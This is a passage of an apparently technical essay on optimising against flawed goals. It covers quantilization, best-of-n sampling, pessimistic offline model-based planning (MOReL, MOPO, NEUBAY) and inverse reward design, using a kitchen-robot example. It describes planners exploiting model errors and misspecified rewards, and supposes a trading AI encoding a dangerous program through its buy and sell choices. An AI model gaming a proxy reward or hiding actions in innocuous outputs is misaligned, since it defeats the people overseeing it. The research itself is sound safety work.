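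Quantilization did best in Hopper, which is not what the theory would have predicted. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, the one environment where the implicit reward was never positive. However, the guarantee is for an ideal quantilizer, whereas Carey's networks had to learn from samples. With q = 0.01, the Video Pinball network would have had about four runs to imitate, compared with 38 for Hopper, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments support quantilization over unrestrained optimisation of a bad proxy, but give only weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

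### One action, a whole plan or a policy

The options in a quantilizer's list can be single actions, whole plans, or policies, which are rules that specify a response to every situation. The 1/q limit applies to whichever kind of option is in the list.

If a robot quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of five actions can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under the base policy. A sequence people would carry out once in 100,000 attempts could happen every time. To keep the whole sequence within a factor of 10, the robot would have to use q = 0.63 (0.1^(1/5)) and could discard only the worst 37% of its options at each step. Quantilizing each action separately could therefore allow harms like the leak of customer data described earlier, in which every step was routine.

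Quantilizing choices separately can make harm more likely than quantilizing them together, even when the choices are unrelated. Suppose a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and wins that many points, and the base policy picks both numbers uniformly at random. Quantilizing each game with q = 1/8 always gives two numbers above 0.875, which the base policy picks with probability 1/64. Quantilizing the pair with q = 1/8 gives a random pair that adds up to at least 1.5. If harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, quantilizing each game makes harm 64 times as likely as under the base policy, while quantilizing the pair makes it 8 times as likely.

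Compounding doesn't matter if the choices are independent and the total harm is the sum of a separate harm from each one. Expected harm then stays within 1/q times the base policy's, however many choices there are. Taylor's thought experiment shows how this assumption can fail. A trading AI buys or sells one share each minute, and the base policy does either with probability 1/2, so neither choice can become more than twice as likely. But another computer happens to record the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program, so the AI could have written a dangerous new AI by choosing when to buy and sell.

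Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q. This takes a lot of computation because the system needs to sample about 1/q complete plans to find one in the top fraction, and a fixed plan can't respond to surprises. A policy can, and choosing one still counts as a single choice under the limit. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at a form of quantilization in 2017 while working on planning with a learned world model, scoring each policy by its estimated performance in the model.

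Another possibility is to limit how often the system visits each state. LessWrong's index lists a version of this by Vanessa Kosoy from 2018, for problems with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them. The system maximises

E_π[R] − η · max_s μ_π(s)/μ_base(s)

where R is the stated reward, μ gives how often a policy visits each state s, and η is the unstated penalty that the base policy might incur on average. The ratio is similar to the one in the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, except that Kosoy uses its maximum and they use an average. An ordinary-looking sequence that leads somewhere people never go would now count as unusual. Kosoy also gave an efficient algorithm for the problem. But the system must predict which states a policy will visit, so if the world model is wrong about this, the limit can fail. Taylor's original limit avoids this dependence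 by applying to the options themselves.

### The limit in bits

A LessWrong user called itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01 this is 6.6 bits, and for q = one in a million it is 20. The argument has two halves:

1. Suppose an optimiser can describe its strategy in only n bits. If the base policy picks strategies roughly as a random program would, a strategy with such a short description has a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q a little below 2⁻ⁿ must then choose that strategy or one that scores at least as well.
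2. Conversely, a fixed pseudo-random procedure can list samples from the base policy. One of the first few multiples of 2ⁿ samples will almost certainly be in the top 2⁻ⁿ. An optimiser can name it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits.

The author concluded that quantilizers fail, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and found this unsatisfactory.

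The first half depends heavily on the base policy. "Type this short program into a computer and run it" may take few bits to describe even if people would almost never do it. A model of people would then give it a much lower probability than 2⁻ⁿ, making a quantilizer much less likely to choose it. The second half applies to any base policy but is less alarming, because the optimiser it describes uses its 6.6 bits to choose among about 100 plans that a person might have made.

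The argument is stronger when a system makes many choices. Five steps with q = 0.1 allow 16.6 bits of selection in total. The trading AI gets one bit a minute, but after a million minutes this is enough to encode a long program.

### Choosing the best of n samples

LessWrong describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Replying to a reader of a Forethought newsletter article on risk-averse AI, one of its authors called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. But best-of-n sampling, a common way of using language models, comes close to quantilization without further training. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model is the base policy and the reward model is the proxy.

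Best-of-n sampling can choose a response only if it is among the n samples, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times its probability under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. If one in 10,000 of the base policy's responses is disastrous, the best of 100 is disastrous at most 1% of the time.

The two methods differ. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks from the top 1%, at the 99.5th percentile on average. The best of 100 samples is at about the 99th percentile on average, because in 37% of cases (0.99¹⁰⁰) no sample is in the top 1%. The quantilizer gets a higher expected score under the same limit, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

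Best-of-n also has a practical weakness, which is that n controls two things at once. Taking more samples finds better responses, but it also loosens the limit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how far the true reward of the chosen response falls short of that of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they found that the shortfall is at most

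C/n + √n · ε

where C measures how poorly the base policy covers the comparison policy's responses, and ε is the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the base policy's responses. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second increases. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000, which is the whole range if rewards run from 0 to 1. They also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow at this rate.

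Experiments show the same pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall, along with a pessimistic variant that kept improving as n grew. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested three language models and found that the reward model's score kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so a designer could not have told from the score alone when to stop. Wrong answers in school mathematics do little harm, but the mechanism behind them here is the one that quantilization is meant to limit.

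The remedy is to set the level of caution separately from the number of samples. Huang and colleagues do this with a χ² penalty, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for policies. Their method ignores responses whose reward is below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their reward exceeds it. With a fixed penalty strength, the method's performance guarantee holds however many samples the system takes.

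Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrived at a simpler solution. They added a different penalty for leaving the base policy and proved that the best strategy is then to sample at random from the top 1/M of its responses. This is exactly Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, the system draws n responses and picks one at random from the best n/M. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

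E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/n

E_M measures how much of the comparison policy remains out of reach when no response can become more than M times as likely. ε_pw is how often the reward model disagrees with the true reward about which of two typical responses is better. The error term has the same form as Carey's k/q, and because it depends on M and not on n, extra samples no longer do harm. The designer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where people don't need this property.

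The two papers reach different conclusions about how good ordinary best-of-n is. Huang and colleagues proved that it can fall short of the best achievable result even with an ideal n. Sriraman and Block proved that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal, and that the χ² method can do much worse than theirs. The results differ mostly because Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward, while Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats a fresh one from the base policy.

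The win rate suits chatbots, since people usually evaluate them by comparing pairs of responses. It is a poor measure of safety because a catastrophic response counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. The average reward is more informative about rare disasters, and the limit on each response's probability is better still.

These results treat a complete response as one choice. The limit loosens quickly if an agent instead uses best-of-n at every step. Picking the best of four complete plans makes any plan at most four times as likely as before, but picking the best of four actions at each of ten steps can make a sequence 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

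## Staying where the model predicts well: pessimistic model-based planning

A pessimistic planner limits itself to actions whose results it can predict, and assumes a bad result for all others. Unlike a quantilizer, which limits itself to actions people might have taken, it may do something no person has ever done, as long as its world model has enough evidence about what will follow.

Most of this work comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out. Each step in the record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Learning offline suits fields such as health care and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. But as He (2023) points out in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a system that plans with a learned world model then can't correct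 the model by exploring.

### Model exploitation

A simulator learned from data is only approximately right, and Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that it can be "pathologically incorrect" outside its training data. Planning makes this worse because a search for the highest predicted score finds plans whose scores the model overestimates as well as plans that are good. Picking plans because of these overestimates is called model exploitation.

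Suppose a kitchen robot compares 900 familiar plans, each really worth 5 points, with 100 unfamiliar ones, each really worth 2. The model's prediction errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. The best-looking familiar plan will have a predicted score of about 6.6, and the best-looking unfamiliar plan about 9.5. The robot picks the unfamiliar plan and gets 2 points. This happens even with an unbiased model, because searching for the highest predicted score favors plans the model overestimates.

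In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) found signs of this in simulated robots learning to run or hop. At first, planning with a learned model and no safeguards worked about as well as some earlier offline methods. But on three of the four robots, real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improving the policy inside the model.

### MOReL step by step

Their remedy, MOReL, has four steps:

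1. Learn a model of the dynamics from the record, meaning the probability that action a in state s leads to each possible next state.
2. Mark every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if there is a guarantee that the model's probabilities for the next state are within α of the true ones. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event.)
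3. Make a pessimistic copy of the model. Known pairs work as the model predicts. Unknown pairs lead to HALT, an extra state that the system can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.
4. Plan in the pessimistic copy with any ordinary planning method.

Plan D, the new machinery, would reach HALT as soon as the robot switched the machine on, so it would score terribly however cheap a burrito the original model predicted. Plan C could avoid HALT if the records covered enough suppliers for the model to predict reliably what a new one would deliver. "Unknown" means only that nobody can guarantee the prediction is right.

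### What the theorem guarantees

Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns in the real world, and J_p(π) the total it earns in the pessimistic copy. Each reward lies between −R_max and R_max, and a discount factor γ just below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less. With κ = R_max, Kidambi and colleagues proved that

J(π) ≥ J_p(π) − [2R_max/(1−γ)] · D − [2γR_max/(1−γ)²] · α

So the score in the pessimistic copy is an approximate lower bound on the real score. D is the total variation distance between the real starting conditions and those learned from the record. The last term covers the prediction errors still allowed for known pairs. It has (1−γ)² in the denominator because an error at one step can affect every later step.

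That last term can be large. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, total rewards range from −100 to 100, and the term is 19.8 if α = 0.001 and 198 if α = 0.01. The second value is nearly the full 200-point width of the range, which makes the guarantee almost useless. But in the experiments, the score in the pessimistic copy never greatly exceeded the real one.

The theorem also limits how much pessimism can undervalue a good policy:

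J_p(π) ≥ J(π) − (the same two terms) − [2R_max/(1−γ)] · E[γ^T]

Here T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real world, and E is the average over possible runs. With the same numbers, reaching an unknown pair could lower the score by up to 181 at step 10, but by only 1.3 at step 500. More data shrinks D and α towards zero, but the loss from T remains if the best policy needs to go somewhere the record doesn't cover. The paper proves that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

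MOReL assumes that the reward function is known, and both J and J_p use it. The guarantee therefore protects only against wrong predictions, and it doesn't cover anything people care about that the reward leaves out. The limit for quantilizers does cover harms that nobody wrote down.

### Estimating uncertainty from disagreement

No available method can guarantee where a neural network's predictions are accurate, so MOReL's practical version uses disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same job. It trains four networks on the same record, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Where the record has many examples, all four must fit them and end up making similar predictions. Where it has none, little holds their predictions together. The measure of uncertainty is the largest distance between any two predictions:

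disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

A pair counts as unknown if this disagreement exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose four networks predict a pan's temperature after five minutes. For the usual hob they predict 180, 181, 181 and 182 degrees, a disagreement of 2. For a type of hob that isn't in the records they predict 120, 175, 240 and 310, a disagreement of 190. With a threshold of 20, using the new hob leads to HALT.

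Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than randomness in the world. If a toaster pops up at a random moment between two and three minutes, networks trained on thousands of slices will still all predict an average of two and a half minutes. But the networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. In plan B, for example, all four would have learned that tins from the cupboard are fine.

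With this detector, MOReL had the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, compared with 5 for the next best method. Its scores depended heavily on how the data was collected. MOReL's simulated four-legged robot scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movements.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that disagreement about the next state can also be a poor guide to which errors matter. Networks might disagree widely about where the crumbs will fall but only slightly about whether the gas is off. Their method instead measures how much the estimated value of the future varies across the ensemble. Other methods don't use uncertainty scores. RAMBO, which He's survey describes, trains the world model to predict results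 that are bad for the current policy while still fitting the record.

### MOPO's graded penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a softer version at the same time as MOReL. MOPO has no HALT state. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u is the uncertainty of the prediction and λ sets the strength of the caution. Suppose the usual cooking has a predicted reward of 6 and a total uncertainty of 0.5, while the new machinery has a predicted reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 3.

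| λ | Usual cooking: 6 − 0.5λ | New machinery: 10 − 3λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | New machinery |
| 1 | 5.5 | 7 | New machinery |
| 1.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | Tie |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Usual cooking |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | Usual cooking |

The two methods treat brief risks differently. If the robot has to use an unfamiliar checkout at the shop and then cooks as usual, MOPO subtracts one penalty and continues the plan, while MOReL may send the whole plan to HALT. Yu and colleagues see this as a potential advantage of the soft penalty. But a high enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty, which is a problem if the uncertain step could do permanent damage.

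MOPO has a guarantee too. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is as large as the theory requires, the penalised score is a lower bound on the real one. The policy π̂ that MOPO selects then satisfies, for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε_u(π)

where ε_u(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along the path that the model predicts for π. In the example, suppose the usual cooking really is worth 6 and λ = 2 is enough for the theory. Whatever the robot selects is then really worth at least 6 − 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 4. Since the model should predict recorded behaviour well, MOPO should do roughly as well as the behaviour in its record, or better, by the stated reward.

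In practice nobody has such a u. Each of MOPO's networks predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the widest range that any network predicts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes penalties of this type as typically based on disagreement, but MOPO's measure also picks up randomness, so it would penalise the toaster however much data the robot had. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose. That is awkward in offline learning, where the obvious way to compare values of λ is to try the resulting policies in the real world.

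Roboticists still use the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the training with a simulated four-legged robot and several values of λ. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward inside the world model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced both the reward and the visits to uncertain states. The policy might not have earned some of the lost reward outside the model, so a lower score inside it doesn't necessarily mean a worse policy.

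### Why limiting states can be looser than limiting actions

Many offline methods have no world model to predict where an unfamiliar action leads, so they keep the policy close to the actions in the record. Kidambi and colleagues argue that this can be too conservative. Suppose the household's cook always walks to the fridge around the left side of the table. These methods would discourage the robot from going around the right side. A world model can predict that the right side leads to the same fridge, and the rest of the plan is then familiar.

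A planner can also join parts of different runs. If one recorded run goes from the shop to the kitchen and another starts in the kitchen and ends with a finished burrito, the planner can plan the whole route even though no single run covered it. MOReL marks pairs of states and actions, not just states, as known or unknown. A pair can count as known without appearing in the record if the model generalises to it reliably.

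Yu and colleagues tested this by giving a simulated two-legged "cheetah" a record of running and then rewarding it for jumping. The best run in the record scored 1,809 on the new task. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best method without a world model scored 1,070. In a second task, an ant-like robot with a record of running straight ahead had to run at an angle. MOPO's lead there was much smaller, with a score of 2,531 compared with 2,333 for the best method without a world model. Planning with no penalty scored 2,971 in the jumping task but only 14 in the angle task.

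The same freedom lets the planner do things that no person would do, provided their results are easy to predict. Pushing a vase off a table is unusual, but any decent model can predict where the vase will end up, so only the reward function can make a pessimistic planner avoid it.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Penalties like MOPO's may work largely for reasons other than guarding against wrong predictions. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, so every prediction was correct and both the uncertainty and the penalty were zero. If wrong predictions had been the only problem, performance should have improved, but the score fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. The table shows four of the nine, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert.

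| Dataset | Penalty method, learned model | Penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

The cause is the way these methods estimate the future. To stop prediction errors from building up, they simulate only a few steps from each recorded state and use a learned value function Q for everything after that. Training repeatedly applies the update

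Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy would take there. Some states are reachable in the last simulated step but never earlier. The update uses their values but never corrects them, because the simulation always stops on arrival. If one of these values happens to be too high, the policy heads for that state, and the error spreads back to the states before it.

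Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional world. They solved the problem completely by correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states visited in training. Their practical fix, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, so it applies pessimism to values instead of predictions.

MOPO-style penalties had been helping by accident, because the model is usually most uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the penalty protects against wrong predictions. This doesn't refute MOPO's theorem, which assumes that simulations run to the end. Sims and colleagues note that learned models of these robots are very accurate. Where models are less accurate, a designer might need both kinds of pessimism.

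### NEUBAY and the Bayesian alternative

One response to the edge-of-reach problem is to simulate much further ahead and drop the penalty altogether. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, do this with an algorithm called NEUBAY. They contrast two ways of handling the many models m that are consistent with a record:

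- Pessimistic: choose the policy π with the highest value of min over m of J(π, m)
- Bayesian: choose the policy π with the highest value of E_m[J(π, m)]

The pessimistic planner optimises for the worst model, while the Bayesian planner maximises the average return over all the models, weighted by their probability. The Bayesian policy has a memory, so it can infer from experience which model is right and change its behaviour.

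Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays out half the time. The record contains no pulls of the other arm, and their ensemble was about ten times as uncertain about it. With a large enough penalty, an agent always pulls the familiar arm, however good the other is. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the unseen arm, then settles on whichever seems better.

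Suppose an agent has 100 pulls and tries the unseen arm ten times before deciding. If that arm wins 90% of the time, the agent can expect 90 wins, 40 more than the cautious agent's 50. If it wins 10% of the time, the agent can expect 1 + 45 = 46 wins, 4 fewer than the cautious agent.

This works because a bad pull does little harm. Plan C is similar, since the robot can order once from the new supplier and go back to the old one if the food is poor. But if plan D's machine burned the kitchen down, the robot couldn't use what it had learned. A Bayesian agent does take such risks into account. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it explores only when the expected benefit of reducing its uncertainty is greater than the action's expected loss. If one model in 100 predicted a fire with a reward of −10,000, the average predicted reward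 would fall by 100 points, probably enough to rule the machine out. But the models may all fail to predict the fire, especially if nothing like it is in the record.

NEUBAY uses an ensemble of 100 networks to represent the possible models and follows a single network throughout each simulation. After H simulated steps, the estimated value of a plan is

(the discounted sum of H predicted rewards) + γ^H · Q(last state)

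The edge-of-reach problem inflates the second term, which shrinks as H grows. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. NEUBAY routinely plans 64 to 512 steps ahead, whereas MOPO typically used 1 to 5. NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement, but to decide when to stop a simulation, which ends once disagreement exceeds its highest value in the recorded data. When the cut-off was lowered to a level that 10% of the recorded steps would exceed, simulations stopped much earlier and the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

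Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It achieved the best known average score on 7 of them, although only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. On average it was close to the best cautious method in one group of tasks and behind it in the others:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
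| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the last two groups, the comparison covers only cautious methods that use a world model.

NEUBAY's results clearly depended on the kind of record. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of low-quality behaviour, as we would expect from the slot machine example, and on 5 of 7 with better behaviour and moderate variety. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with decent behaviour but little variety. If a record shows a good way of doing something and little else, there is less to gain by doing something different, and the model has less evidence about what would happen.

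Adding a penalty to NEUBAY sometimes helped a lot, raising the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one narrow dataset for a hopping robot. Across the 12 D4RL tasks, small penalties barely changed the average score, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. In the mazes, even a small penalty hurt performance, although a different cautious method did best there. The right amount of caution varied between datasets, and the tuning for NEUBAY and its competitors relied on tests in the true environment, which a real offline system couldn't run.

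Later work is divided over pessimism. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids it, on the grounds that it limits how well a Bayesian agent can adapt. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that penalties often do harm when the uncertainty estimates are poor, and instead trains the value function to account for uncertainty about the dynamics. Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, a method from the same year that simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and keeps the penalty. Its long simulations helped most when the penalty was strong, so planning far ahead doesn't require dropping the penalty.

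All of these benchmarks measure average reward in a simulator, where a robot that falls over starts again. This makes them a poor test of whether pessimism prevents rare disasters, though they are a fair test of whether it wastes opportunities. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where the system can adapt as it goes, and suggest that designers restore the penalty where safety is critical.

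## Whether caution about prediction also guards against a wrong goal

MOReL and MOPO keep a planner where its world model predicts well, but both take the reward function as given. They also protect against a reward that leaves something out if the outcomes the model predicts badly are the same ones that the goal's examples don't cover. The two don't always coincide:

| | The goal's examples cover the outcome | The goal's examples don't cover the outcome |
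|---|---|---|
| **The model predicts it reliably** | The usual burrito (plan A) | The robot throws out everything else in the fridge to make room for a large batch of burritos |
| **The model doesn't predict it reliably** | An ordinary recipe on an unfamiliar hob | A burrito from untried machinery (plan D) |

The goal's examples here are burritos that the household has judged, both good and bad. The unfamiliar hob may cook the food or burn it, and the household has judged both results. The emptied fridge is the opposite case, because the robot has recorded plenty of things going into the bin and its model can forecast exactly what will happen to the food. But the fridge was never emptied in the examples, so nobody had a reason to object to it.

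A pessimistic planner avoids the bottom row, which includes plan D, but it may still empty the fridge. Improving the world model only moves outcomes from the bottom row to the top row, so plan D would then be in the top row with the emptied fridge.

The table assumes that the goal is right about the outcomes its examples cover. The robot that learned to open the wrong drawer shows that the goal can be wrong about these outcomes too. Caution about unfamiliar outcomes can't correct that mistake, because these outcomes are familiar.

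### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Caution about predictions sometimes protects against a bad goal by accident. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline systems on deliberately wrong rewards, replacing the reward at every recorded step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They ran five algorithms, none of which plans with a world model, on 15 datasets of simulated walking and running robots and 15 object-handling tasks.

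The hopping robot's true reward favours staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalises both. But when ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, learned from the negated reward on one dataset, its hopper stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 for the recorded behaviour. The table shows ATAC's scores under the true reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. "Medium-replay" data come from many different policies.

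| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Trained on true reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the object-handling tasks, each dataset had 10 runs of a script that performs the task and 100 runs of the same script with noise added. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded in 92% of trials with the negated reward and 82% with the true one, compared with 58% for plain imitation. On drawer opening, it succeeded in only 35% of trials with a reward of zero, compared with 88% for imitation.

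These experiments did use some information about the true goal. Li and colleagues deleted the recorded steps in which the hopper or walker fell, because otherwise falling would have counted as familiar. For most of the algorithms, they also ran each dataset and reward with up to four settings that affect pessimism. They then kept the setting that did best by the true reward, which someone who had only the wrong reward couldn't do.

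### Staying inside the data

Li and colleagues call the cause a survival instinct, meaning that a pessimistic system has an incentive to stay where it has data. In MOReL, for example, if the reward is zero everywhere, a plan can lose points only by reaching the HALT state, and it loses fewer the later it gets there. The planner therefore picks the plan that stays longest where it has data. A negated reward can make ordinary steps lose points as well, so the HALT penalty must outweigh those losses to have the same effect.

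The paper proves that several pessimistic algorithms, including MOReL and MOPO, approximately maximise the reward they are given subject to staying inside the data. Whether this leads to good behaviour depends on the data. Li and colleagues call data positively biased if any policy that stays inside them and does well by the wrong reward also does well by the true one. Let ε be the most true reward that such a policy can lose compared with the best policy, π*. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies

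J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

(1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(π̂ has left the data by step t) ≤ ι

where J is the true total reward and ι becomes small with enough pessimism and data. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the data cover everything the best policy does.

Data can become positively biased in several ways. If all the data come from the best policy, ε is zero, because only following that policy keeps the agent within the data. Stopping bad runs early also creates a bias. Li and colleagues built a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings ended when the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. All three wrong rewards produced a policy that reached the key, while imitation failed.

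Imitation failed because it considers one step at a time. Suppose someone recording a cook switches the camera off whenever the pan starts to smoke. The record includes turning the gas to full, so an imitating robot may do that and end up with a smoking pan and no recorded way to continue. A pessimistic planner takes the later steps into account and keeps the gas lower. Choosing only recorded actions therefore isn't enough to produce the survival instinct, which concerns long-run behaviour.

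### When the data don't protect

Broad data weaken the effect because they leave many ways to survive. The cheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps, so bad runs are no shorter than good ones. In its medium-expert data, scores range from about 0 to nearly 100, and ATAC with a wrong reward did worse than the recorded behaviour. Less pessimistic algorithms can fail even on narrower data. One of them, CQL, scored 81.4 on the walker's medium data with the true reward, but between 1 and 15 with the wrong rewards.

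Rare bad behaviour is also a problem. The cook in the quantilization example leaves meat out overnight once in 1,000 dinners. Because the data include this behaviour, a pessimistic planner that ranks plans by price could leave meat out every time, while quantilization would make this at most 1/q times as likely as it was for the cook.

Data can also be biased toward bad behaviour. If the cook wasted food at every dinner, a robot that kept to the recorded behaviour would waste it too, even with a reward that penalised waste. Li and colleagues warn that offline systems may pick up gender or racial biases in the same way, and that changing the reward labels won't easily remove them.

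They propose estimating how positively biased a dataset is with

Ĵ* / (Ĵ* − J_worst)

where Ĵ* is the estimated best possible score and J_worst is the lowest score from the three wrong rewards. (If J_worst is at least Ĵ*, the estimate is infinite.) Taking 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the cheetah's medium-expert data. But this estimate requires the true reward, so it isn't available when the designers don't know what their goal has left out.

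A practical use of the theorem is to remove harmful behaviour from the data before training. Li and colleagues did this with 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleting every step the benchmark labelled as costly. ATAC's total cost then stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16, though on one it was right at the limit. The best specialised safety method for each dataset, which used all the data and was given the limit, did so on 7. On some tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's cost was nearly six times the limit. Someone also has to label the harmful steps, so the method works only for dangers people have already thought of.

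Later researchers have tried to screen out this effect. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained systems on the same three wrong rewards to check its own datasets, on the grounds that data which produce good behaviour without the true reward are unsuitable for testing methods that learn rewards. This makes sense for a benchmark, but all three rewards are crude. A reward that is mostly right but omits one important thing would probably be a more realistic test.

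The protection may also weaken as world models improve. In the theorem, only what is in the data counts as familiar, but a model that generalises well can predict much more. Training it on more varied data also widens what it can predict. Both help the robot cook on an unfamiliar hob, but they also increase the number of outcomes, like the emptied fridge, that the model predicts well but the goal's examples don't cover. Li and colleagues didn't run experiments with world models, but suggest them as future work.

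### Treating the written goal as evidence

Some methods apply pessimism to the reward as well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, which estimates both rewards and the results of actions from data and subtracts a penalty where the estimates are uncertain. The penalty lowers the score of actions with few recorded rewards, but the method still treats the recorded rewards as correct.

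Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead treat the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer intended. They assume that designers write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The probability of writing reward r̃ when the intended one is r is then

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(b · J_train(r̃, r))

J_train is how much of the intended reward r a robot would earn in the training environment by pursuing r̃, and b is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing an r̃ that makes J_train high. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training are about equally likely to be the intended one, even if the designer wrote only one of them down.

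Suppose the kitchen robot's written reward gives 8 points for emptying the fridge and cooking a full batch, and 5 points for cooking half a batch. The fridge had room in every kitchen the designer considered, so a reward or penalty for wasted food would have made no difference there. Suppose also that the intended reward is equally likely to give −20, 0 or +20 points for a fridge full of waste.

| Points for the waste | Empty the fridge | Cook half as much |
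|---|---|---|
| −20 | −12 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| +20 | 28 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 5 |
| Worst case | −12 | 5 |

If the robot chooses the plan with the best average result across the possible goals, it empties the fridge, because averaging cancels out its uncertainty about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the plan with the best worst case. The robot then cooks half as much, even though its forecast of the emptied fridge is perfect.

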